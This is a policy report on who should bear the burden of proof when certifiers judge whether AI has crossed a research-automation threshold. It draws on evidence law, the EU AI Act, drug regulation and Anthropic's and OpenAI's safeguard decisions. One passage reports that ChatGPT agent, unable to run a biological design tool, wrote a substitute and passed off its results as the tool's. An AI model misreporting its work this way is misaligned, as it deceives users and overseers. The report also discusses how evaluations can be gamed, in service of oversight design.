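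The committee notes to the *Rules of Evidence* show that lawmakers struggled to choose between the two versions for the American federal rule. The Supreme Court proposed Morgan's in the 1970s, and its advisers rejected Thayer's because they thought its effect was too "slight and evanescent". The House of Representatives proposed as a compromise that the jury weigh the presumption itself as evidence. The Senate objected that this would confuse juries, and pointed out that California had repealed a similar rule after 93 years of trouble. Congress settled on a text that leaves the burden of persuasion on the party who had it originally. Most courts read this as Thayer's view, although, as *§ 5.05 Federal Rule 301* notes, Congress can still write a Morgan presumption into a particular statute. Anyone drafting a presumption about AI therefore needs to specify whether it follows Thayer or Morgan.

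Who bears the burden of proof matters more when the standard of proof is higher. Suppose the party with the burden must show that its claim is at least 75 percent likely to be true. If the burden is on those who believe AI has crossed the threshold, the certifier declares a crossing only when its probability is at least 0.75. If the burden is on the developer, who must show that AI has not crossed, the certifier declares a crossing whenever its probability is above 0.25. The result therefore depends on who bears the burden whenever the probability of a crossing is between 0.25 and 0.75.

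Under the preponderance standard, the cut-off is 0.5 whichever side bears the burden of proof, so the burden matters only in a tie. But a certifier who can only narrow the probability to between 0.4 and 0.6 is effectively in a tie, and METR's evidence about Anthropic could easily leave a reader in that position.

The same arithmetic converts a cut-off probability into a presumption. If a missed crossing would be three times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.25, and AI is presumed to have crossed the threshold unless the developer shows with 75 percent confidence that it has not.

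### The European Union's presumption about large models

The EU AI Act contains a working presumption about systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose AI models could do across the EU. Although the presumption does not concern research automation, it is a useful precedent because it replaces a capability that is hard to judge with a number that is fairly easy to calculate.

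In the European Commission's *Article 51*, the basic fact is that training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The presumed fact is that the model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, so its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

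The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing budgets before training, the presumption of systemic risk can apply before the model exists, unlike one based on a benchmark trend. With its notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. The Commission must reject these arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not demonstrated its claim.

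This is much closer to Morgan's view than to Thayer's. A provider can't remove the presumption just by producing a few poor benchmark scores, and it seems to lose if the Commission remains unsure. The Act doesn't specify how sure the Commission has to be. The Commission also refuses to accept safeguards as a rebuttal, so a dangerous model still counts as dangerous for this purpose even if it has good filters.

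According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a provider's arguments against the presumption fail, the extra duties apply from the time its model passed the threshold. If the arguments succeed, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision. The presumption therefore stays in force while the Commission considers the case, and a provider can't postpone its duties by prolonging the argument.

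The Commission can also designate a model that has not passed the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A similar rule for research automation would let a developer bring new evidence while limiting how often it could reopen the dispute.

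Penalties have backed the presumption only since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

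By early December there seemed to be no public report of a provider trying to rebut the presumption, even though the European Commission has a channel for submitting such arguments. This doesn't show that nobody has tried. The Commission has to publish a list of models that pose systemic risk, but if a rebuttal succeeded, the model would just not be on the list. Most providers whose models pass the threshold may also find it easier to accept the duties than to tell customers and regulators that their model is far behind the best.

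More providers may soon want to rebut the presumption. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold, and experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but it had not committed to an update. The basic fact is a fixed amount of training compute, while the presumed fact is that a model matches the most advanced models, which keep improving. If the leading developers triple their training compute every year, a model that matched theirs at 10^25 operations will, three years later, have used one twenty-seventh of the compute of the leading models. The presumption then covers many models that are far from the most advanced.

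A presumption about research automation would face a further problem, because the models that matter most may never go on sale. *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces a definition that excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission counts a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product it sells, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. It remains unclear whether a model that only helps to build its successor is covered. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office included the automation of AI research in a review of technological developments it presented to an advisory forum in November.

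### How Anthropic moved the burden

Anthropic's policy has handled doubt in three ways since 2023. According to the policy's change log, the 2023 version relied on tests chosen in advance and a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's later example, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. At twice that pace, it lasts about five, so the buffer gives developers less time when AI is speeding up research.

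In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the preset tests with a duty to make an affirmative case that its models were "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. It did so because preset tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm much too early, its most accurate tests changed often, and the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to know how large the buffer should be. The new wording also put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so if the evidence was unclear, the company had not met it.

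Under the 2026 wording, by contrast, the company treats the research automation threshold as met "if we determine" that it is.

| Policy version | What someone has to show | What happens if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The results of preset tests, with a sixfold buffer | The test results decide |
| 2024 | The model is "sufficiently far" from the threshold | Anthropic has not made its case |
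| 2026 | AI has met the threshold | Anthropic does not have to treat the threshold as met |

The 2024 and 2026 wordings set opposite defaults. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a model has crossed the threshold. Under the 2024 wording, the company would fail to make its case, because nobody could call that model "sufficiently far" from the threshold. Under the 2026 wording, it would have nothing to declare if determining something means finding it more likely than not.

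The change may matter less in practice than on paper. Under all three versions Anthropic judged its own evidence, and a burden of proof is weak if the party bearing it also decides whether it has been met. Anthropic must still publish a risk report every three to six months, discuss whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds, and put significant effort into investigating the case *for* risk. In legal terms, it still has a burden of producing evidence, but it no longer loses if that evidence fails to persuade.

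The company also recommends a demanding burden for the whole industry once AI crosses the threshold. Each developer should then make a "strong argument" that, for example, its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. This burden begins only after someone finds that the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best if third parties determined which developers have to make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Third parties would then decide, instead of the developer, whether the duty applies, and a presumption would give them a definite rule to use.

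### Drug approval and safety cases

Drug regulation is the best-known example of placing the burden of proof on the developer. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. They could start selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected, so if the agency was too slow or overworked to act, the drug was approved by default. Congress changed this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. Since then the FDA has had to approve each new drug before it can be sold, and manufacturers have had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe.

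The FDA traditionally asked for two convincing trials. If a worthless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of looking effective in one trial, its chance of looking effective in both is 1 in 1,600. Manufacturers can meet such a strict standard because they can give the drug to some patients and a placebo to others. An AI developer can't run the same year of research twice, once with AI and once without. So drug approval is a good precedent for who should bear the burden of proof, but a poor one for how high the standard should be.

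Engineers in other dangerous industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made offshore oil operators write them after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people. The operator has to identify what could go wrong and explain why its precautions are enough, because it knows the platform better than any inspector. Anthropic says safety cases inspired the evaluation process in its 2024 policy.

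A safety case can fail if its writers have already decided what it will conclude. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. A company that believes its models are far from a threshold could easily do the same. Putting the burden of proof on the company is useful only if someone outside it reads the argument critically and can reject it.

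### Which fact should trigger the presumption

For research automation, the designer of a presumption has to choose a basic fact that is closely connected to the threshold being crossed but easier to establish. American courts have struck down presumptions because they lacked a rational connection between the basic fact and the presumed one. In 1929 the Supreme Court rejected a Georgia rule that presumed a railroad negligent whenever a train injured someone, because a collision at a railroad crossing does not indicate who was at fault.

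Benchmark saturation is the easiest basic fact to check, because outsiders can run tests like CORE-Bench without seeing a company's internal data. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

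Models saturate tests long before they automate research. Suppose a certifier starts with a probability of 0.2 that a developer has crossed the threshold. If tests are saturated at 95 percent of developers that have crossed and 80 percent of those that have not, saturation raises the probability only to 0.23. A presumption based on saturation would apply to every leading developer at once, even though saturation is very weak evidence that any of them has crossed.

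Counting code has a different weakness. The Decoder reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code entering Anthropic's production codebase, but a developer can increase the amount of code by writing it less concisely.

The share of research that AI leads is closer to what people mean by automation, and Anthropic now measures it. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported in September that the company had published this share along with other measures of the pace of AI development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

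To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level of automation. In August 2026 Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none of it was fully autonomous.

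The index improves on a survey of 16 staff, but attaching a presumption to it in its present form would be risky because Anthropic chooses the categories and its models do the grading. If AI leads one of four equally weighted kinds of task, the index is 25 percent. Splitting that kind into three would mean AI leads three of six, which raises the index to 50 percent without any change in how people work. Merging categories could also lower it. An outside evaluator could prevent much of this by fixing the categories and their weights for several years and regrading a random sample by hand.

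Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work is weak evidence of the pace of progress. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, researchers would work only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). In Cotra's simple model, that gives an acceleration factor of about 1.08. AI would have to do 89 percent of the work instantly to reach a factor of 2. AI's help with the other tasks presumably adds a good deal, but the index doesn't measure how much faster that help makes them. The index is better suited to Anthropic's substitution route, because a company in which AI does none of the research fully on its own has good evidence that its models can't yet replace all of its researchers.

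The measured pace has the closest connection to the acceleration route. The trigger should be set below the threshold because a noisy measurement will often fall below the true value. The table shows how often each trigger would apply to a developer if each measurement were as noisy as METR's benchmark estimate.

| Measured pace that triggers the presumption | True factor is 1.3 | True factor is 1.6 | True factor is 2.0 |
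|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times baseline | 18% | 66% | 96% |
| 1.75 times baseline | 3% | 29% | 80% |
| 2 times baseline | Under 1% | 8% | 50% |

A trigger of 2 would miss half of the developers whose pace had exactly doubled. A trigger of 1.5 would catch nearly all of them. It would also catch most developers whose pace had risen by a factor of 1.6, but a false alarm would only require these developers to explain themselves, because they could rebut the presumption.

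The rule has to fix the measure in advance. METR's estimate was 1.9 with only Anthropic's models and 1.4 with everyone's, so a developer allowed to choose which models to count could stay below 1.5 without changing anything about its research. It could also leave out its newest internal models. The rule should name the index, the baseline period and the models to include, and let an outside body run the tests.

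| Basic fact | How easy it is to measure | How a developer could manipulate it | Connection to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated tests | Easy, and outsiders can do it | Hard to manipulate if outsiders run the tests | Weak: models saturate tests early |
| AI leads a set share of research | Hard, and needs internal records | Redefine tasks or adjust the grading | Moderate for substitution, weak for acceleration |
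| Pace above 1.5 times baseline | Moderate, once the formula is fixed | Hold back models or argue for a different baseline | Strong for acceleration |

The measured pace is the best of these, even though it lags behind the research that causes it. A designer worried about the lag could use the AI-led share to trigger a lighter duty, such as an outside audit, without presuming that the threshold has been crossed.

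A rule might read: *if an outside body finds that a developer's capabilities have advanced more than 1.5 times as fast as in the baseline period, the certifier presumes that the threshold has been crossed, unless the developer shows with 75 percent confidence that it has not.* Suppose the measured pace is 1.9 times the baseline, and the developer answers that the rise came from a one-off improvement in training. After weighing all the evidence, the certifier puts the probability of a crossing at 0.4.

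On Thayer's view, the developer's answer removes the presumption, and a 40 percent chance that AI has crossed the threshold isn't enough for a declaration. On Morgan's view, the developer also wins under a preponderance standard, because it has shown a 60 percent chance that AI hasn't crossed. The rule as written requires 75 percent, so the presumption stands. That would be harsh if the consequence were a halt to development, but reasonable if it were logging or an outside review. For a delay, the same presumption could use a preponderance standard.

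### Burdening the party that holds the evidence

The main argument for putting the burden on developers is that they hold nearly all the evidence. Anthropic knows which experiments its models designed, how it spends its computing power and how its unreleased models score. A regulator or outside evaluator knows only what the company chooses or is required to show it. The company can explain an apparent doubling much more easily than an outsider can establish one.

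When a party withholds evidence, courts sometimes go further and infer that the evidence would have hurt that party. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to be valued. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

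The strength of an adverse inference depends on why someone might withhold the evidence. Suppose the probability that a developer has crossed the threshold is 0.4 before it refuses to release its internal data. If 70 percent of developers that had crossed would refuse, but only 10 percent of those that had not, the refusal raises the probability to 0.82. But a developer may have trade secrets to protect whether or not it has crossed. If 90 percent of those that had crossed would refuse, and 80 percent of those that had not, the probability rises only to 0.43.

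Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment look more like the second case. The company said the details could help other developers move faster, which would be a good reason to keep them from the public whether the factor was 1.5 or 2.5, so it would be unfair to conclude much from the redactions alone. But this concern is a poor reason to withhold evidence from a reviewer who has promised confidentiality. Anthropic's own policy accepts this for formal external reviews, in which the company may redact only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights.

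The best rule would therefore apply the inference when a developer refuses an approved reviewer's request for specific evidence, but not when it redacts public documents. American federal courts similarly let a jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. A developer that never kept records of last year's experiments may have been careless rather than hiding something, although that excuse becomes weaker once a rule requires it to keep them.

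### Objections to putting the burden on developers

The common objection that nobody can prove a negative applies only to some ways of wording the burden. A developer could never show that no possible use of its models would speed up research dramatically, but it can support the claim that "the acceleration factor is below 2" by measuring that factor.

The standard of proof determines whether the burden is fair. Suppose a developer's true factor is 1.6, and the developer measures exactly 1.6 with a method as noisy as METR's. The developer can then be about 92 percent confident that the factor is below 2, which meets a 75 percent standard but not a 95 percent one. At a true factor of 1.8, its confidence would be about 75 percent, so it could pass or fail the 75 percent standard. These figures leave out disagreements about which models or baseline to use, which is another reason to fix the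 formula first. Under a moderate standard, developers well below the threshold can clear themselves, but those close to it often can't. That seems right, since nobody else can be sure about the close cases either.

Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. METR's assessment took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks, plus the time of the Anthropic staff who answered questions. That expense is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing power, but it could be heavy for a small laboratory. Few people are qualified to do the work, and thirty such reviews a year would occupy about 16 of them full time. Anthropic argues that any requirement to provide risk analyses should try to spare smaller developers. A presumption does this better than a universal duty, because only developers that trigger it have to answer. It could also exempt developers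 that are well behind the leaders.

The objection about incentives is the hardest to answer. Once the presumption applies, a developer has a strong reason to look for evidence, because it loses without it. Before then, the developer has a new reason to avoid producing the basic fact that triggers the presumption. If an internal index can trigger a burden, some companies will stop publishing the index, and Anthropic, which published one voluntarily, would have been punished for its openness.

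The law could avoid some of this by requiring every large developer to submit its models for the same tests and treating a missing result as though it had exceeded the trigger. Similarly, when a provider fails to report a model with systemic risk in the EU, the Commission may designate the model anyway. Voluntary measures such as Anthropic's index should not count toward the trigger until everyone has to report them.

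A developer that bears the burden might also run many studies and submit only the most favourable one. If AI has crossed the threshold and each study has a 20 percent chance of wrongly finding otherwise, five independent studies have a 67 percent chance of producing at least one favourable result. Drug regulators faced the same problem, and American law now requires companies to register most clinical trials publicly, so that they can't hide unfavourable ones. AI developers could register their studies with the certifier before running them and hand over every result. A developer that left out a registered study would then have to explain why.

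## Whether failing to rule out crossing should count as crossing

Even if a developer registers every study and hands over every result, the certifier may be unable to tell whether AI has crossed the threshold, so it needs a rule for unclear cases. If such cases count as "not crossed", a developer can go without the extra safeguards for as long as the evidence stays unclear, but if they count as "crossed", a developer well below the threshold may have to carry the duties for just as long.

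### Three findings instead of two

A certifier rules a crossing in by showing, to the required standard of proof, that AI has crossed the threshold, and rules it out by showing to the same standard that AI has not. If the certifier can do neither, the finding is indeterminate. For example, if the threshold is an acceleration factor of 2, the certifier could require the whole 95 percent interval to lie above 2 to rule a crossing in, or below 2 to rule it out.

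| 95 percent interval | Finding |
|---|---|
| 2.2 to 3.1 | Ruled in |
| 1.2 to 1.8 | Ruled out |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | Indeterminate |

The last row shows METR's interval for Anthropic's benchmark trend. These data neither establish nor exclude a doubling, so someone who wants to deny or announce one can truthfully cite whichever of those facts suits them.

When estimates are this noisy, most plausible results are indeterminate. The central estimate would have to be below about 1.46 to rule out a doubling, or above about 2.73 to establish one. Lowering the standard of proof to 75 percent confidence in either direction shrinks the indeterminate range to between 1.80 and 2.23, which still includes METR's 1.9.

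Anthropic already uses three outcomes for some of its biological tests. In one, a model must work through the steps of acquiring and designing a virus. A score below 50 percent rules out the level of danger that calls for stronger safeguards, a score above 80 percent rules it in, and a score in between leads to more evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79 percent on an influenza task and 90 percent on a coronavirus task, according to its system card, the safety report released with the model.

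A certifier that can state a probability, such as 0.4, can act without a third finding of "indeterminate" by comparing that probability with the cut-off for each duty. But "not crossed" could mean either that the certifier measured the factor well and found it low, or that it hardly measured it at all. Having an indeterminate finding makes public which of these is true, and gives everyone a reason to ask for better measurements when the evidence is weak.

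### How precise a measurement would have to be

If METR's central estimate of 1.9 is exactly right, the doubling threshold lies 0.051 above it on the logarithmic scale. The upper end of a 95 percent interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate, so ruling out a doubling requires a standard error below 0.051 / 1.96, or 0.026. METR's interval implies a standard error of about 0.159, roughly six times that limit. The wider upper half of the interval implies one of 0.198, nearly eight times the limit.

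The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of independent measurements, so reducing it six- to eightfold would take roughly 40 to 60 times as much data. Anthropic releases far too few models for that. More scores also wouldn't help much if their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, an unlimited number of measurements would still leave the standard error at 89 percent of its original size. A sixfold reduction is possible only if the correlation is below about 0.03.

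The factor would also probably change while the certifier was collecting the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. By the time a certifier established that the factor had been 1.9, it might already be 2.3.

This is difficult mostly because the estimate is so close to the threshold. If the estimate were 1.6, the standard error would have to fall by only about 28 percent.

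### Testing for the absence of a difference

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. An ordinary significance test assumes that the drugs work equally well, and the researchers look for data surprising enough to reject that assumption. Failing to reject it proves little, because a trial with six patients will usually find no significant difference even if one of the drugs is much worse.

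A non-inferiority trial reverses the starting assumption. The researchers choose a margin, say 10 percentage points in the cure rate, and assume that the new drug is worse by at least that much until the data show otherwise. Suppose the new drug does 1 point worse in the trial. If the interval runs from 14 points worse to 12 points better, the trial fails. If it runs from 6 points worse to 4 points better, the trial succeeds, although the best estimate is the same. The researchers therefore benefit from running a larger, more careful trial.

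Equivalence testing applies a margin in both directions. American regulators generally accept a generic drug as equivalent to the original if the 90 percent interval for the ratio of the amounts absorbed lies between 80 and 125 percent. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the Food and Drug Administration, explained in 1987 why it is better to test against each of the two limits than to look for a difference and fail to find one.

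A duty to rule out a crossing is a non-inferiority test with the threshold as its margin. The certifier assumes the factor is at least 2, and the developer has to reject this with data. Since only the upper end of the interval matters, the certifier could reasonably use a one-sided test with a 5 percent error rate. With an estimate of 1.9, passing this test would still require a standard error about five or six times smaller than METR's.

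Such tests also have a weakness that drug researchers call biocreep. If each new drug is compared only with the last and is 4 points worse, five in a row can each pass a test that allows a 10-point loss, yet the fifth will be 20 points worse than the original. AI developers run the same risk when they judge a model by how little it differs from its predecessor, so they should compare each model with a fixed baseline.

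### What each default encourages developers to measure

The default determines whether a developer benefits from good measurements or bad ones. Suppose one developer has a true factor of 2.5 and another has a true factor of 1.6, which are equally far from the threshold of 2 on a logarithmic scale. The certifier allows a 5 percent chance of wrongly overturning the default for a developer exactly at the threshold.

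| Standard error | Default is "not crossed": chance of finding that the developer at 2.5 has crossed | Default is "crossed": chance of clearing the developer at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of METR's | 88% | 88% |
| Same as METR's | 40% | 40% |
| Twice METR's | 17% | 17% |

If doubt means "not crossed", the developer at 2.5 can cut its chance of a declaration from 40 to 17 percent by doubling the noise in its measurements. It can do this without falsifying anything, by surveying fewer people, testing fewer models or letting an old benchmark saturate. If doubt means "crossed", the developer at 1.6 can raise its chance of clearing itself from 40 to 88 percent by halving the noise. Measuring badly wouldn't help the developer at 2.5 under this rule, because its chance of clearing itself is less than 1 percent at all three noise levels.

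This is a good argument for making "crossed" the default, but it has limits. A developer at 1.9 has a 9 percent chance of clearing itself with METR's precision and only 16 percent with half the noise, so it may not bother to improve its measurements. The calculation also covers only random error, and a developer that chooses a flattering baseline can produce a narrow interval that is entirely below 2 but wrong.

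### Safeguards without proof in 2025

AI developers have already adopted safeguards against biological weapons without establishing that a model required them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. But the model had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers thought its behavior was different in kind from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic therefore "could not rule out the need" for the protections.

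In its announcement, Anthropic presented the protections as a precaution that its policy allowed, and wanted to practise using them before it was sure they were necessary. But the company bore the burden of proof at the time, so the protections seem to have been compulsory for a model that it couldn't show was far enough below the threshold.

The protections included AI classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous answers. They also made the model's weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic expected the protections to block some harmless requests by mistake and to raise computing costs moderately, but it still released the model on schedule.

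OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its High threshold in biology, but treated the system as High. The evidence was mixed. The biosecurity group SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, and ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. On another set of virology questions, it did no better than earlier models. When it couldn't run a biological design tool, it wrote its own substitute and misrepresented the results as the tool's.

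OpenAI's main reason was a version of biocreep. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and it thought that several small improvements could together carry a model across it.

Fortune (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who could not be sure the system would enable a novice to do severe harm, but thought releasing it without thorough safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI later applied the same classification to the reasoning version of GPT-5, again without definitive evidence.

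These are good precedents for adding safeguards because of doubt, but weak ones for stopping work. Both companies could sell their products from the first day, and adding the safeguards probably cost them much less than a long delay would have. Both treated their models as if they had crossed the threshold but didn't declare that they had, so they could be cautious without asserting something they couldn't prove.

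### How Anthropic ruled out research automation for Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic handled doubt about research automation differently. In late 2025, its threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It couldn't test this directly, so it used easier tasks to rule out models that couldn't do the job. Models that passed would need closer examination.

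Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the scores at which the tests stop being useful. Anthropic still found that the model had not crossed the threshold, partly because it had only just reached those scores. Anthropic also relied on its staff's impressions of the model and on a survey of 18 of its heaviest users, none of whom thought it could replace an entry-level researcher.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. It scored 0.61 on one set of research tasks, where only a score below 0.60 would have ruled out a crossing. On another task, it used an experimental setup to make low-level code 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. Anthropic called its case for ruling out a crossing "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed itself in a "gray zone", but still determined that the model did not cross the threshold.

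That decision depended mostly on the survey of 16 staff. Five of them initially gave answers that pointed towards a crossing. Three thought the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the software around it, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

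METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how this procedure favoured a negative result. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. The survey's title and introduction also revealed its purpose. The lowest probability on offer was "less than 50 percent", so sixteen people who each saw a 40 percent chance would have produced the same unanimous result as sixteen who saw none. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations. It recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people enter any figure.

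Anthropic still bore the burden of proof at the time, so on a strict reading it should have treated the threshold as crossed when it called the margin unclear. The verdict made little practical difference, because the company already had the ASL-3 security that a crossing would have required and published its promised sabotage risk report anyway.

This was a sensible result, but it depended on the duties being light enough to adopt voluntarily. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down and could not be relied on for Claude Opus 5.

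When Opus 5 arrived in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model "does not cross" the threshold and was not close to substituting for the company's researchers. This sounds more confident than the February finding, even though the models had improved. The threshold had changed in the meantime from replacing an entry-level researcher to replacing the whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress. METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the new threshold, so an indeterminate finding on acceleration would have been more accurate than a plain negative.

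### Why demanding thresholds favour "not crossed"

One critic of biological-weapons thresholds argued in 2026 that a demanding threshold tilts findings towards "not crossed" even when the assessors are honest. An assessor needs evidence about nearly every step to find that a model can help develop a novel weapon from start to finish, but only one missing or uncertain step to find that it can't. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so the evidence always comes from partial tests, and an assessor can always call it suggestive but insufficient. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but added protections against them anyway.

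The argument applies well to a threshold for replacing researchers. Anthropic's staff reported that Opus 4.6 had enough raw ability for entry-level research but lacked taste in choosing simple solutions and had trouble managing week-long tasks. Those gaps were enough to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold, however good it was at everything else.

The conjunction problem again explains part of the tilt. If a job requires ten independent abilities and a model has a 90 percent chance of possessing each, the chance that it has all ten is 35 percent. An assessor who then finds "not crossed" isn't biased, because the threshold requires all ten.

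The argument is more convincing as a criticism of where developers put their thresholds. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results, while people still choose the overall direction. That one missing ability would justify finding that the systems had not fully automated research, but the situation would not be safe, because they could still speed research up enormously.

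Assessors can also raise the requirement after seeing results. In an earlier version of a trial measuring how much Claude helps experts write a virus protocol, Anthropic treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 as an important sign of rising capability. It later lowered the figure to 1.8, after consulting experts about what would matter in a real laboratory. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the change did not affect the result. But the lower figure made the threshold harder to reach, and a rule that let assessors make such changes freely would be easy to abuse.

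The critic proposed adding intermediate warning levels, each tied to a bottleneck and to data that a company can collect, such as how much human correction a model needs. The company would choose the levels in advance and would have to justify not adding safeguards once a model reached one. For research automation, one level might be the ability to complete week-long projects with no more help than a new employee gets.

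This seems better than treating every doubt about the final threshold as a crossing, because a certifier can establish that a model has reached an intermediate level. It would help less with acceleration thresholds, because the pace of progress is a single quantity. Showing that a model lacks some ability cannot disprove a doubling, and the main obstacle is noise.

### When doubt never ends

If doubt counts as crossing, developers may never again be able to show that they have not crossed. Once a model saturates a test, the stronger models that follow saturate it too. Anthropic warned in the Opus 4.5 system card that clear rule-outs might soon be difficult or impossible with its current methods, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The rule would then count every leading developer as having crossed from some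 date on. That would do little harm if crossing triggered only a light duty such as logging, but if it triggered a burdensome one, lawmakers would have imposed that duty without anyone deciding that the evidence justified it.

Declarations would also become less informative. Suppose each of ten developers has a 10 percent chance of having crossed, and the certifier requires 95 percent confidence to rule out a crossing. The certifier would have to declare that all ten had crossed, and on average nine of the ten declarations would be false. Anyone who heard such a declaration would learn only that the probability of a crossing was above 5 percent.

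Iraq is the most notorious example of a burden of proof that could not be met. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and account for them. Inspectors soon uncovered a large nuclear weapons programme that earlier international inspections had missed, so the Council had good reason not to take Iraq's word. In November 2002 the Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply and 30 days to provide a complete account. Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages with little new evidence.

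Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological inspections, told the Security Council in February 2003 that an Iraqi document suggested some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned against jumping to the conclusion that the agent existed, but he couldn't rule it out. In this report's terms, the finding was indeterminate. In March, he estimated that the key remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The United States and its allies invaded that same month.

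The Iraq Survey Group, a multinational team of more than a thousand people, then searched the occupied country. It found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. In its main report, in 2004, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, ended its nuclear programme the same year and abandoned its biological programme by 1996. Iraq had destroyed many of the weapons secretly, without inspectors or adequate records, so it could not prove that they were gone. The group also judged that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think that Iraq might still have such weapons.

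A developer could be in a similar position, below the threshold but unable to show it. It may have kept poor records of how its researchers worked before they used AI, which makes a baseline hard to establish. It may also have encouraged investors to believe that its research is more automated than it is.

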